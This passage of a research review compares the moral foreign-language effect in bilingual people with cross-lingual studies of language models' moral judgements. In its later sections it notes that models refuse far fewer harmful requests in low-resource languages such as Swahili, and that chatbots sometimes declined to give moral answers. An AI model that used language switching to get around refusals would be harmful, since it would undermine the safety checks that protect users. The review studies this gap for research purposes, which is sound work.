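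In another 2021 study, Gai and Puntoni found that using a foreign language made people cheat more when they thought cheating would make them look bad, and tended to make them cheat less when they thought it would make them look clever. People may therefore care less about how others see them when using a foreign language, which could make them more or less honest.

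## What do people lose in a second language: emotion, norms or understanding?

A single dilemma can't show whether people who would push a man off a footbridge to save five others are less averse to killing him or more concerned about the five. There are only two answers, so a weaker motive against pushing looks the same as a stronger motive for it. In a dissertation on the foreign-language effect, Hayakawa notes that two research teams explained similar results in opposite ways. Costa and colleagues favoured weaker feelings as the explanation, while Cipolletti and colleagues thought a foreign language made people reason more systematically.

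Research on psychopathy has the same problem. People with strong psychopathic traits are more willing to push the man, but they probably don't care more than others about saving lives. *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that they are less bothered by causing harm.

### Pairs of dilemmas

Process dissociation separates aversion to harm from concern for outcomes by using two versions of each dilemma. In an example from *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024), a police officer has caught a bomber and could torture him to find his remaining bombs. In the incongruent version, the bombs could injure many people outside cafés, so aversion to harm favours refusing to torture him, while concern for outcomes favours going ahead. In the congruent version, the bombs would only spray paint on nearby objects, so both motives favour refusing.

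The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a share $U$ of a person's answers. In those cases, the person rejects the harmful act in congruent dilemmas and accepts it in incongruent ones. In the remaining cases, aversion to harm decides with probability $D$, and the person rejects the act in both versions. Otherwise, the person accepts it in both. The chances of rejecting the act are therefore:

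$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$:

$$U = P(\text{reject}\mid\text{congruent}) - P(\text{reject}\mid\text{incongruent})$$

$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{incongruent})}{1-U}$$

In an invented example, people using their first language reject the act in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. $U$ is then 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and $D$ is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. If the rates in a second language are 72% and 45%, $U$ is 0.27 and $D$ is about 0.62. People accept more harm in the incongruent dilemmas (55% instead of 50%) even though their concern for outcomes is weaker, because their aversion to harm has weakened more.

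The two changes can also cancel out. If people reject 70% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones in the second language, $U$ falls to 0.20 and $D$ to about 0.63. An experiment with only incongruent dilemmas, such as the footbridge, would show no effect of language.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the researchers' assumptions about what people find harmful or worthwhile. Peressotti and colleagues dropped a pair about abortion because 78.5% of participants accepted the act in the congruent version, where the researchers had expected most people to reject it.

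A low $D$ also doesn't show that someone felt less. Weak feelings about harm would lower $D$, but so would difficulty recalling the rule against causing harm.

### Which tendency weakens?

*Reading dilemmas in a foreign language* (Muda, Niszczota and colleagues, 2017) compared Polish speakers' responses to moral dilemmas in Polish and in English. It used process dissociation to measure separately people's tendency to avoid causing harm and their tendency to choose the best overall outcome. Both tendencies were weaker in English. The researchers suggest that people reading in a foreign language care less about all the potential victims, including those they could save.

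*Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in six experiments. Almost 1,300 native speakers of German, English or Spanish judged ten pairs of dilemmas, either in their first language or in a foreign language that most had learned in class. Depending on the experiment, they said whether the act was appropriate, whether it was morally correct or whether they would do it.

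Participants were less averse to harm in the foreign language in all six experiments, by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. They were also less concerned about outcomes, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, although this drop was reliable in only three experiments. Their acceptance of harm in the incongruent dilemmas barely changed.

The researchers conclude that a foreign language dulls emotion rather than making people deliberate more. They have good evidence against extra deliberation, which should have increased concern for outcomes. Other experiments support them on this point. In a 2014 study by Costa and colleagues, described in Hayakawa's dissertation, people did about equally well in both languages on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs one euro more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. In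 another experiment, people using a foreign language were more likely to miss the trick in a question about how many animals Moses took onto the ark.

The evidence for dulled emotion is weaker, because $D$ doesn't measure emotion. Dulled aversion to harm also doesn't explain why concern for outcomes fell by about as much.

Nadarevic and colleagues also object that neither Muda and colleagues nor Hayakawa and colleagues found that people accepted more harm in a second language in ordinary incongruent dilemmas, so their results may not explain why other experiments did. Cancellation could explain why neither group found the effect. Hayakawa and colleagues also suggest that people may judge a dilemma differently when they see it alongside its congruent version.

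### Reluctance to act

In these dilemmas, causing harm always requires action, so someone who prefers to do nothing will seem averse to harm. The CNI model corrects for this by adding dilemmas in which following a moral rule requires action. In one variant of the footbridge dilemma, a man is about to fall in front of the train. His body would stop it and save the five, but you could grab his arm. Following the rule now means grabbing him, although more people would survive if you did nothing. The model uses answers to four such versions to estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

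In 2019, Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski used the model with Polish speakers who read dilemmas in Polish or in one of four foreign languages. According to Nadarevic and colleagues, participants were less sensitive to both norms and consequences in a foreign language. Their preference for inaction didn't change, so a greater willingness to act can't explain the result.

*Beyond Trolleyology* argues that distress at the thought of causing harm should mainly make people reluctant to act. If so, the 2019 result fits weaker sensitivity to norms, or weaker feelings about breaking them, better than it fits a weaker aversion to harm. But the same review reports that more empathetic people are more sensitive to norms, so lower empathy could also have contributed.

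Nadarevic and colleagues used the CNI model in the two preregistered experiments described earlier and found no reliable effect of language on any of the three measures.

Two later studies using process dissociation found that only aversion to harm fell. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) tested 237 Russian students in Russian or English. Peressotti and colleagues tested 608 Italians, who each judged the dilemmas in only one language, either Italian, English or Venetian (a regional language of north-eastern Italy).

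| Study | First language | Second language | Aversion to harm, or sensitivity to norms | Concern for outcomes | Acceptance of harm in incongruent dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muda and colleagues | Polish | English | Lower | Lower | No clear change |
| Hayakawa and colleagues | German, English or Spanish | English, Spanish or German | Lower | Lower on average | No clear change |
| Białek and colleagues (2019) | Polish | English, German, Spanish or French | Lower | Lower | No clear change |
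| Nadarevic and colleagues | German | English | No reliable change | No reliable change | No clear change |
| Kirova and colleagues | Russian | English | Lower | No clear change | Higher (50%, up from 42%) |
| Peressotti and colleagues | Italian | English or Venetian | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |

Five of the six studies found less aversion to harm or less sensitivity to norms, and none found greater concern for outcomes. The studies differ mainly on whether concern for outcomes also falls.

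### Does weaker emotion explain the choice?

If weaker emotion causes the effect, people should feel less distress in the foreign language, and those who feel less distress should accept more harm. Accounting for distress should then shrink the difference between languages. Researchers test these predictions with a mediation analysis.

In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, 152 native Chinese speakers judged the footbridge and switch dilemmas in Chinese or English and rated how upset, worried and sad each one made them feel. Distress averaged 5.38 on a seven-point scale in Chinese and 4.88 in English. It fell by about the same amount in both dilemmas, but participants were more accepting of harm in English only in the footbridge dilemma. They rated pushing the man about 1.4 points more permissible in English, and this difference hardly changed when the researchers took distress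 into account.

Participants also found the switch dilemma slightly more distressing than the footbridge dilemma (5.30 versus 4.96). This weakens a common argument for the emotional explanation, that language affects people's answers to the footbridge dilemma because that dilemma is more upsetting.

These ratings are a limited test of emotion. Participants gave them after judging, so their choice may have influenced the distress they reported. People may also use words such as "upset" differently in a foreign language. If the ratings measured distress poorly, the analysis could have missed a link. However, Hayakawa's dissertation notes that Chan and colleagues also found no mediation in 2016.

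Other studies did find a link with emotion. The dissertation describes another 2015 paper by Geipel and colleagues, in which people judged violations of taboos and social norms less harshly in a foreign language. Lower distress partly accounted for this in the more emotional cases. Kirova and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kyriakou, Foucart and Mavrou, in which people used more emotionally intense words to justify their decisions in their first language. This difference helped explain their choices in highly emotional dilemmas. But people chose those words after deciding, so the words may reflect the decision rather than what caused it.

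In their first two experiments, Hayakawa and colleagues measured empathy, enjoyment of thinking and performance on puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. Together, the three measures accounted for 26% of the drop in aversion to harm in the first experiment, although that figure could be due to chance, and 40% in the second. Empathy made up 45% of each share, or only about 12% and 18% of the whole drop. The difference in empathy between languages was not quite statistically significant in either experiment.

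Physical measurements of emotion would be a better test, but when Kirova and colleagues published their study in 2023, they knew of no research on the moral foreign-language effect that had measured emotion objectively. The weaker contrasts in pupil and skin responses described earlier therefore don't show that weaker emotion leads people to sacrifice someone.

### Rules learned in another language

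*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* favours the other main explanation, that a foreign language makes rules harder to recall. People learn rules against pushing others and against keeping lost property, but no general rule against flipping switches. This would explain why a foreign language made people more accepting of pushing the man and of keeping cash from a lost wallet, but not of flipping a switch to divert the train.

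In the crying baby dilemma, a parent can stop soldiers from finding a group of villagers only by smothering a baby. The ban on killing clearly applies, yet language had no reliable effect. The researchers suggest this is because the baby will die either way, so smothering it saves the others without adding a death. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the result.

They also suggest how the rules might become tied to the first language. People recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them, and parents teach many rules by telling children what not to do. In one large collection of parents' speech, 99% of remarks about rules of conduct concerned prohibited actions.

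Regional languages help separate this explanation from the emotional one. Many Italians learn Venetian as small children and speak it at home, but schools, churches and public institutions use Italian. According to Peressotti and colleagues, Miozzo and colleagues found in 2020 that people were more willing to push the man in Venetian and Bergamasque, another regional language, than in Italian. Yet the regional languages didn't evoke weaker emotion.

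Peressotti and colleagues then used process dissociation to compare Venetian with English. About 73% of the Venetian speakers had learned Venetian before age five, while 4.5% of the English speakers had learned English that early. Aversion to harm still fell by similar amounts in the two languages.

| Languages compared | Aversion to harm (D) | Concern for outcomes (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian → English | 0.739 → 0.690 | 0.365 → 0.337 |
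| Italian → Venetian | 0.766 → 0.701 | 0.361 → 0.331 |

The drop in aversion to harm was statistically significant, but the drop in concern for outcomes was not. This is good evidence against the idea that the effect requires a late-learned, emotionally distant language. It isn't conclusive, because Peressotti and colleagues relied on the earlier study for evidence about emotion instead of measuring it themselves.

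The Venetian results also count against the idea that people learn moral rules mainly from their parents' reprimands. Participants used Venetian with family 47% of the time, so many of them probably heard reprimands in it as children. Peressotti and colleagues instead suggest that people form their moral views largely through schools, public institutions and the media, where Venetian and English are both rare.

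That description fits Venetian better than English. The English group reported using English for about two-thirds of their reading and viewing, so Italian was far from their only language for media. The explanation could still hold if people form their moral views before they start using English this much, but the study didn't test that.

Another possibility is that it feels odd to answer a formal questionnaire in Venetian, which people rarely write. The Venetian group listened to the dilemmas while the English group read them, but this probably didn't matter much, because Italian speakers gave similar answers either way.

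### Supplying a norm

In *Language and Culture Interact in Moral Decision-Making*, Brieke, Wang and Harris (2024) tried to supply the missing norms. They presented dilemmas to people who had grown up speaking Chinese and learned English later. Each dilemma came with the supposed answers of previous participants, most of whom were either for or against the sacrifice.

Participants moved towards the majority in both cases in English, but only when the majority favoured the sacrifice in Chinese. If people have less access to their own norms in English, they may rely more on what others seem to think.

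However, people also follow a majority when they are unsure they have understood a question, which is more likely in a second language. A majority against the sacrifice may also have been unable to change many answers in Chinese because most participants already agreed with it. In the study of Chinese speakers described above, only 9.7% accepted the push when they read the footbridge dilemma in Chinese, and Brieke and colleagues' participants may have been similar.

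### Confusion can make people look less moral

Someone who answers at random rejects about half of both congruent and incongruent dilemmas. This gives a $U$ of 0 and a $D$ of 0.5, so random answers can lower both measures.

In the invented example, people rejected 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones in their first language. If a fifth of their answers in a second language were random, these rates would become 74% and 50%. $U$ would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and $D$ from 0.71 to 0.66, even if nobody's moral views or feelings had changed. Nadarevic and colleagues raise the possibility that this happened in the earlier studies in which both tendencies weakened.

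Hayakawa and colleagues tried to prevent this. Participants had to correctly answer a question about a paragraph before they began, and they later translated one of the dilemmas. These checks would have excluded people who understood very little, but not those who occasionally missed an important detail.

Random answers always reduce $U$, so they don't easily explain a study in which only $D$ falls. Kirova and colleagues found this pattern in Russian speakers, whose aversion to harm was 0.35 standard deviations lower in English, while their concern for outcomes was almost identical.

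In the Italian study, $U$ fell slightly in both second languages. If random answers caused all of that fall, they would have made up about 8% of answers. A rough calculation from the average scores suggests that this many random answers would explain about half the drop in $D$. Confusion could have contributed substantially to that drop, although the change in $U$ may have been due to chance.

Among the Russian students who read in English, those who reported understanding the dilemmas better showed both more aversion to harm and more concern for outcomes. Kirova and colleagues suggest that people can't fully respond to harm or benefits whose scale they haven't grasped.

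These ratings don't show that better understanding caused the difference. Participants rated their own understanding, and only in the English condition. More attentive people might understand more and answer more consistently in any language. Most participants also thought they had understood almost everything, and the average rating was 9.0 out of 10.

The results may also underestimate the effect of poor understanding. Kirova and colleagues excluded 11 students who scored low on an English test and 100 who didn't finish the survey. If weaker readers were more likely to give up in English, the study lost the people most likely to be confused.

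### Does proficiency matter?

If a second language changes moral judgement because it is hard to understand, the effect should shrink as people become more proficient. Studies have found that proficiency can matter, but their results differ on which tendency it affects.

In Kirova and colleagues' study, students with lower scores on the English test showed less concern for outcomes in English than in Russian, while those with higher scores showed about the same concern in both. Hayakawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in two of the three experiments in which concern for outcomes reliably fell. Neither study found that proficiency affected aversion to harm.

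Peressotti and colleagues found that less proficient speakers of both English and Venetian showed a larger drop in aversion to harm, while proficiency had no reliable effect on concern for outcomes. Cognitive load would produce the reverse pattern, because less proficient readers would use so much effort on the language that they had less left for comparing outcomes, while their reaction to killing someone would still take little effort.

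The studies may disagree partly because they measured proficiency differently. Hayakawa and colleagues relied on people's ratings of their own ability, while the other two studies also tested it. Self-ratings can be unreliable. Peressotti and colleagues randomly assigned participants to judge the dilemmas in English or Italian, and the English group afterwards rated their English higher than the Italian group did.

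*Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024) reviews 57 experiments on bilingual people's choices in moral dilemmas and argues that differences in proficiency may partly explain why the foreign-language effect appears inconsistently. It classes participants' proficiency as intermediate in 28 experiments and high in 29. None involved people with only basic knowledge of the language, who would be most likely to misunderstand the dilemmas. Of the studies it considers, 86% measured proficiency only by self-ratings.

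### Weighing the explanations

Another possibility is that people reading a dilemma in a foreign language imagine foreigners and care less about them. Hayakawa's dissertation describes a 2017 experiment in which Corey and colleagues told Spanish speakers whether the people in the footbridge dilemma were Spanish or American. Those reading in English were more willing to push the man in both cases. *Foreign language sways moral judgment* also reports evidence that this can't be the whole explanation, as it found greater leniency towards acts that don't involve sacrificing one person to save five, such as selling someone a defective car.

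Poor understanding is the most convincing explanation for lower concern for outcomes, at least in some groups. The drop in concern was concentrated among less proficient speakers in Kirova and colleagues' study and in two of Hayakawa and colleagues' experiments. Poor understanding can also reduce measured aversion to harm, but it can't easily explain why the Russian speakers showed less aversion to harm and just as much concern for outcomes.

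Less access to norms explains more of the remaining results than weaker emotion does. It fits the leniency about lost wallets and defective cars, the changes in Venetian and the failure of distress ratings to predict choices. However, the evidence that norms are harder to recall comes mostly from the same judgements that researchers want to explain. Brieke and colleagues tested the idea more directly by supplying norms, but the results have other possible explanations.

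Emotion may still contribute, especially in upsetting cases. It may also be hard to separate from norms, since part of knowing a rule may be feeling uneasy about breaking it. If so, a language that made the rule harder to recall would also weaken the feeling, and neither $D$ nor a single rating of distress could show which change came first.

"Loss" is also a strong word for changes this small. Even in the study that found a significant drop in both English and Venetian, average aversion to harm in each language was still more than 90% of its level in Italian.

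## Do models' moral judgements change with language the way people's do?

Most of the experiments on people used moral dilemmas, while most of the tests of models used harmful requests. A fairer comparison needs models' answers to moral questions in several languages.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, later revised) tested 13 open models in English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi. The models reasoned in writing about short scenarios, then judged whether an act was acceptable or chose between two acts. The researchers measured how well these answers matched those of human annotators using an F1 score, where 1 means full agreement.

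Two sets of scenarios came from English and one from Chinese, and the researchers machine-translated each into the other languages. On the English sets, models agreed with the annotators most when working in English. Translation errors could explain that, but models had no advantage in Chinese on the Chinese set. They scored highest there in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

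A fourth set, UniMoral, avoids translation because its scenarios and judgements come from speakers of each language. Models still scored highest in English, at 0.75. They reached 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.57 in Russian, but only 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The Hindi score is suspiciously low. If the annotators' answers were evenly split between two options, a model that always chose the same option would score 0.33. The models may therefore have given one-sided or unusable answers in Hindi rather than expressed a different moral outlook, though Farid and colleagues don't test this. Each language also had its own scenarios, so the Hindi ones may have been harder.

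An agreement score falls whether a model becomes harsher or more lenient, so these results also can't show whether models accept more harm in some languages, as people sometimes do.

The models' reasoning varied less than their answers. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label the ethical theories in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. However, some prompts in every language specified which ethical theory to apply, which would make the explanations more alike.

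### Changing the language of the reasoning

*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) reported that the language of a prompt affects models' ethical reasoning. But a model that reads a story in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese, so the effect could come from the language of the story or the language of the reasoning. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two by giving nine models stories in English or Chinese and telling the models to reason in English or Chinese.

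The researchers took 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They adapted another 1,048 from the Chinese set that Farid and colleagues used. For each combination of languages, they measured how often a model judged the narrator to be in the wrong.

Changing the language of the reasoning moved this rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit stories and 6.9 on the Chinese ones. Changing the language of the story moved it by 3.5 and 3.3 points. Averaging the rates that Li and colleagues list for each model gives different figures (about 11 points for reasoning and 7 for story on the Reddit stories, and 6 and 2 on the Chinese ones), but the language of the reasoning still has the larger effect.

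These averages don't account for direction, and some models' judgements changed mainly when the languages were mixed. On the Reddit stories, Grok 4 blamed the narrator 34.4% of the time when everything was in English and 28.8% when everything was in Chinese. The rate was 53.6% when it reasoned in Chinese about an English story and 48.4% when it reasoned in English about a Chinese story.

Li and colleagues also examined which moral considerations, such as care, loyalty and authority, predicted the verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the models' overall harshness changed. This resembles weak harm salience because the same considerations count but lead to a milder verdict. However, overall harshness isn't a measure of harm, and many of these stories are about family quarrels or rudeness.

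There are also more mundane explanations. The models' reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English, and verdicts tended to be more lenient when the reasoning was shorter. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story.

### More lenient in which language?

When the story and the reasoning were both switched from English to Chinese, models blamed the narrator less often, by about 6 percentage points on the Reddit stories. The drop was less than half as large when Google Translate produced the Chinese versions. Li and colleagues compare this leniency to the moral foreign-language effect, but note that models aren't bilingual speakers.

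If the comparison with people is right, models should be more lenient in the language they handle less well. Models from Chinese companies have probably trained on a larger share of Chinese text than other models, so they should become less lenient than the others when the language switches to Chinese. The per-model results, which include four models that Li and colleagues tested only in matching languages, suggest the opposite.

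| Stories | Developers | Narrator blamed: all English | Narrator blamed: all Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Five Chinese | 40.1% | 28.4% |
| Reddit | Eight others | 39.2% | 37.0% |
| Chinese set | Five Chinese | 34.6% | 27.5% |
| Chinese set | Eight others | 31.4% | 29.9% |

Li and colleagues don't group the models this way, and 13 models are too few for a firm conclusion. Developers also rarely publish their training mixtures, so some of the Chinese models may handle English at least as well as Chinese. But the difference remains without Baidu's Ernie, which had the largest drop. These results don't support the idea that models are more lenient in a weaker language.

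### Two chatbots and 1,675 bilingual people

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) puts 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and compares their answers with those of 1,675 Persian-speaking Iranians in earlier experiments, who answered in Persian or in a second language, usually English. But the study reports only one answer per chatbot for each scenario and doesn't compare the chatbots' answers in Persian and English, so it can't show whether language affects their judgements.

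Asked whether they would push the man off the footbridge, with yes and no as the only choices, both chatbots answered no, while 36% of people answered yes. When flipping a switch was also an option, both chatbots chose it. They sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to pick an option. These refusals are a problem for any comparison with people, because a model that declines to answer hasn't judged the act wrong.

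The human results were also inconsistent. About the same share of people would push the man when asked in Persian (37%) as in English (35%). In English, more people were willing to meet a judge socially to gain favour in a court case (48%, against 35% in Persian), but slightly fewer were willing to lie on a CV (19%, against 22%). In a scenario about removing one's own son from a ventilator to save five patients, people gave more weight to outcomes in Persian, the reverse of the usual finding.

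### Do models represent emotion alike across languages?

Researchers can test whether a model's activations represent emotional words similarly in different languages. They usually look at valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense it is).

In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) studied 200 emotion terms in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin. They used an algorithm to group the terms by how similar their activations were in three open models. In the middle layers, only 13% to 27% of translation pairs initially fell in the same group. After they removed the similarity that comes from sharing a language, 61% to 81% did, compared with 16% to 21% expected by chance. This fits the earlier description of an activation as the sum of a concept part and a language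 part.

Some concepts differed between languages. In English, "frustrated" was close to "angry", while its Spanish counterpart was closer to words for discouraged and distressed. Linguists had already found this difference among speakers. In all three models, valence was easier to recover from the activations than arousal.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, derived directions for emotions such as fear and anger from artificial sentences and compared them with directions derived from real texts. Average cosine similarities ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 and were about as high for Spanish, German, Italian, French and Hindi texts as for English ones. Results were weakest in Hindi, but steering along these directions still made models about 50 percentage points more likely, on average, to identify the intended emotion in Hindi.

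However, a cosine ignores length, so these results show that emotional meaning carries over but not that it is equally strong.

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, found a less consistent pattern. They wrote nine short stories, each evoking an emotion or a neutral mood, and found the direction along which a model's activations for the stories differed most. In Qwen3-4B, the direction from the English stories separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.83, while directions from Japanese, Arabic and Russian translations did no better than chance. In mT0-base, a much smaller model built for many languages, the directions from all three translations worked better than the English one.

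Radwan and colleagues attribute Qwen's failure to a bias towards English. But the main difference between nine translated stories could be something other than pleasantness, such as style. In that case, Qwen might still represent pleasantness in Japanese, along a direction that this method doesn't find.

The same method failed for arousal in text and barely worked for toxicity, with an AUC of 0.59 on real toxic comments. Valence is also a poor substitute for harm, since a request for help with a eulogy is sad but harmless, and a cheerful request for a phishing email is harmful.

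These studies make it less likely that models lose emotional meaning whenever the language changes, at least among widely written languages. They provide little evidence about harm salience, because none of them measured harm or refusal across languages, or included a language as poorly represented as Swahili or Yoruba. Emotional meaning and harm salience may be connected, since Radwan and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which suppressing emotion features changed a model's behaviour. A separate experiment would need to test whether emotion signals weaken in Yoruba and whether that makes refusals less likely.

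### Where people and models look alike

None of these studies gave people and models the same task in two languages each. Any comparison is therefore an inference from separate experiments.

In both people and models, the effects tend to be larger in less familiar languages. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) cites research by Čavar and Tytus (2018) suggesting that people favour the greater number less often in a foreign language as they become more proficient in it and more at home in its culture. Models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with less text online. But familiarity does not always predict the effect in people or models. Italians showed less aversion to harm in Venetian, which most of them had learned as small children, and Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer harmful requests in Swahili than in Yoruba.

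Models and bilingual people are most alike in that both can recognise harmful or disturbing content in a non-dominant language but respond to it less strongly. Spanish speakers rated disturbing sentences as equally disturbing in Spanish and English, but their pupils reacted about half as much in English. Models can usually still tell harmful Swahili requests from ordinary ones, but their internal harm signal is weaker than in English. The evidence that this signal affects behaviour is much stronger for models. When researchers strengthen it, refusals return, whereas most human studies have found no link between weaker arousal and people's decisions.

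The idea that norms are tied to the language people learned them in also has a parallel in models, because developers teach models to refuse mostly in English. But children learn rules while they are still learning to speak, whereas a model has usually learned all its languages before developers train it to refuse. This order makes the idea easier to test in models, since a developer could teach one copy of a model to refuse in English and another in Swahili.

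The results of Costa and colleagues count against the idea that using a language also leads people to judge by the norms of its speakers, and Farid and colleagues found little evidence that this happens in models. The moral values of the people who annotated each UniMoral scenario rarely predicted the models' choices, and how much the annotators valued care didn't predict those choices in any of the six languages.

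### Where the comparison breaks down

The effects differ greatly in size. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the average refusal rate was 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Converted to Hedges's g with the formula used for human choices, this difference is an effect of about 1.2, roughly five times the pooled human effect of 0.23. By the same formula, the drop in blame from English to Chinese in Li and colleagues' experiment is only about 0.1.

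This comparison is rough because it treats average rates as if they came from groups of people, and because Chinese is a high-resource language. But it suggests that moral judgement and refusal may change with language in very different ways. A model's judgement of a family quarrel probably draws on a large amount of ordinary text about right and wrong. Refusal depends much more on a later stage of training that may include almost no Swahili.

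Bodily arousal has no clear equivalent in a model. If a classifier can recover the intensity of the word "terrified" from a model's activations, the model represents what the word means, but that isn't evidence that it reacts to the word. People can also know that a word is intense without sweating when they read it. A harmfulness score is more like that knowledge than like arousal, except that it also affects whether the model refuses.

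The tasks also differ, because answering a harmful request doesn't save anyone. The closest human task would be asking people to help with something plainly wrong. The experiments on lying and cheating are the most similar to this, and they found no consistent effect of language.

Finally, some models, most clearly Grok, do worse in English, their best-covered language. Some human experiments have also found reversals, but the reversals were mostly small or limited to one dilemma. Weaker harm recognition in less familiar languages can't explain Grok's results, but a company's choices about how readily a model should help in English could.

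### An experiment with both people and models

A direct test would give people and models the same pairs of dilemmas in the same languages. Swahili and English would suit this well, because many people speak both and models differ widely in how well they refuse harmful requests in Swahili. Native speakers would write half of the dilemmas in Swahili and half in English, and bilingual people would check the translations. The participants would include some people whose first language is Swahili and others whose first language is English, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to one language.

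Each pair would have a congruent and an incongruent version, so that process dissociation could estimate aversion to harm ($D$) and concern for outcomes ($U$) separately. Everyone would also answer questions about what would happen to each person in the story. The researchers would measure people's pupils as they read. For models, they would record the harmfulness score at the last token of the dilemma and the refusal score at the end of the prompt. They would take the same measurements with neutral stories for comparison.

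Testing models requires some extra precautions. A model that rejects every harmful act in English, however good the outcome, gets a $D$ of 1 and a $U$ of 0. If it accepts a fifth of the acts in both versions in Swahili, $D$ falls to 0.8 and $U$ stays at 0. That could be a real loss of aversion to harm, but the estimate of $U$ would be useless because it was already at the bottom of the scale in English. The dilemmas would therefore have to be mild enough that models accept some harm in English. The researchers should also count refusals to answer separately, and they shouldn't treat a hundred answers from one model as answers from a hundred people.

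The same models would then respond to harmful requests and matched harmless ones in both languages. If weak harm salience explains their failures, models whose harmfulness scores drop more in Swahili should also show larger drops in $D$ and refusals, while still answering the comprehension questions correctly. Strengthening the harmfulness direction should then restore $D$ and refusals. If the models misunderstand the dilemmas, $U$ should fall too, and their mistakes on the comprehension questions should predict which dilemmas they judge differently in the two languages.

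To test the role of norms, the researchers could train copies of one model to refuse harmful requests in English only, in Swahili only or in both, leaving moral dilemmas out of the training. If the training changed refusals in Swahili but not $D$, the models' moral judgements and refusals would have to depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. The human foreign-language effect would then be a poor guide to why models answer harmful requests, even if models showed a similar effect in the footbridge dilemma.
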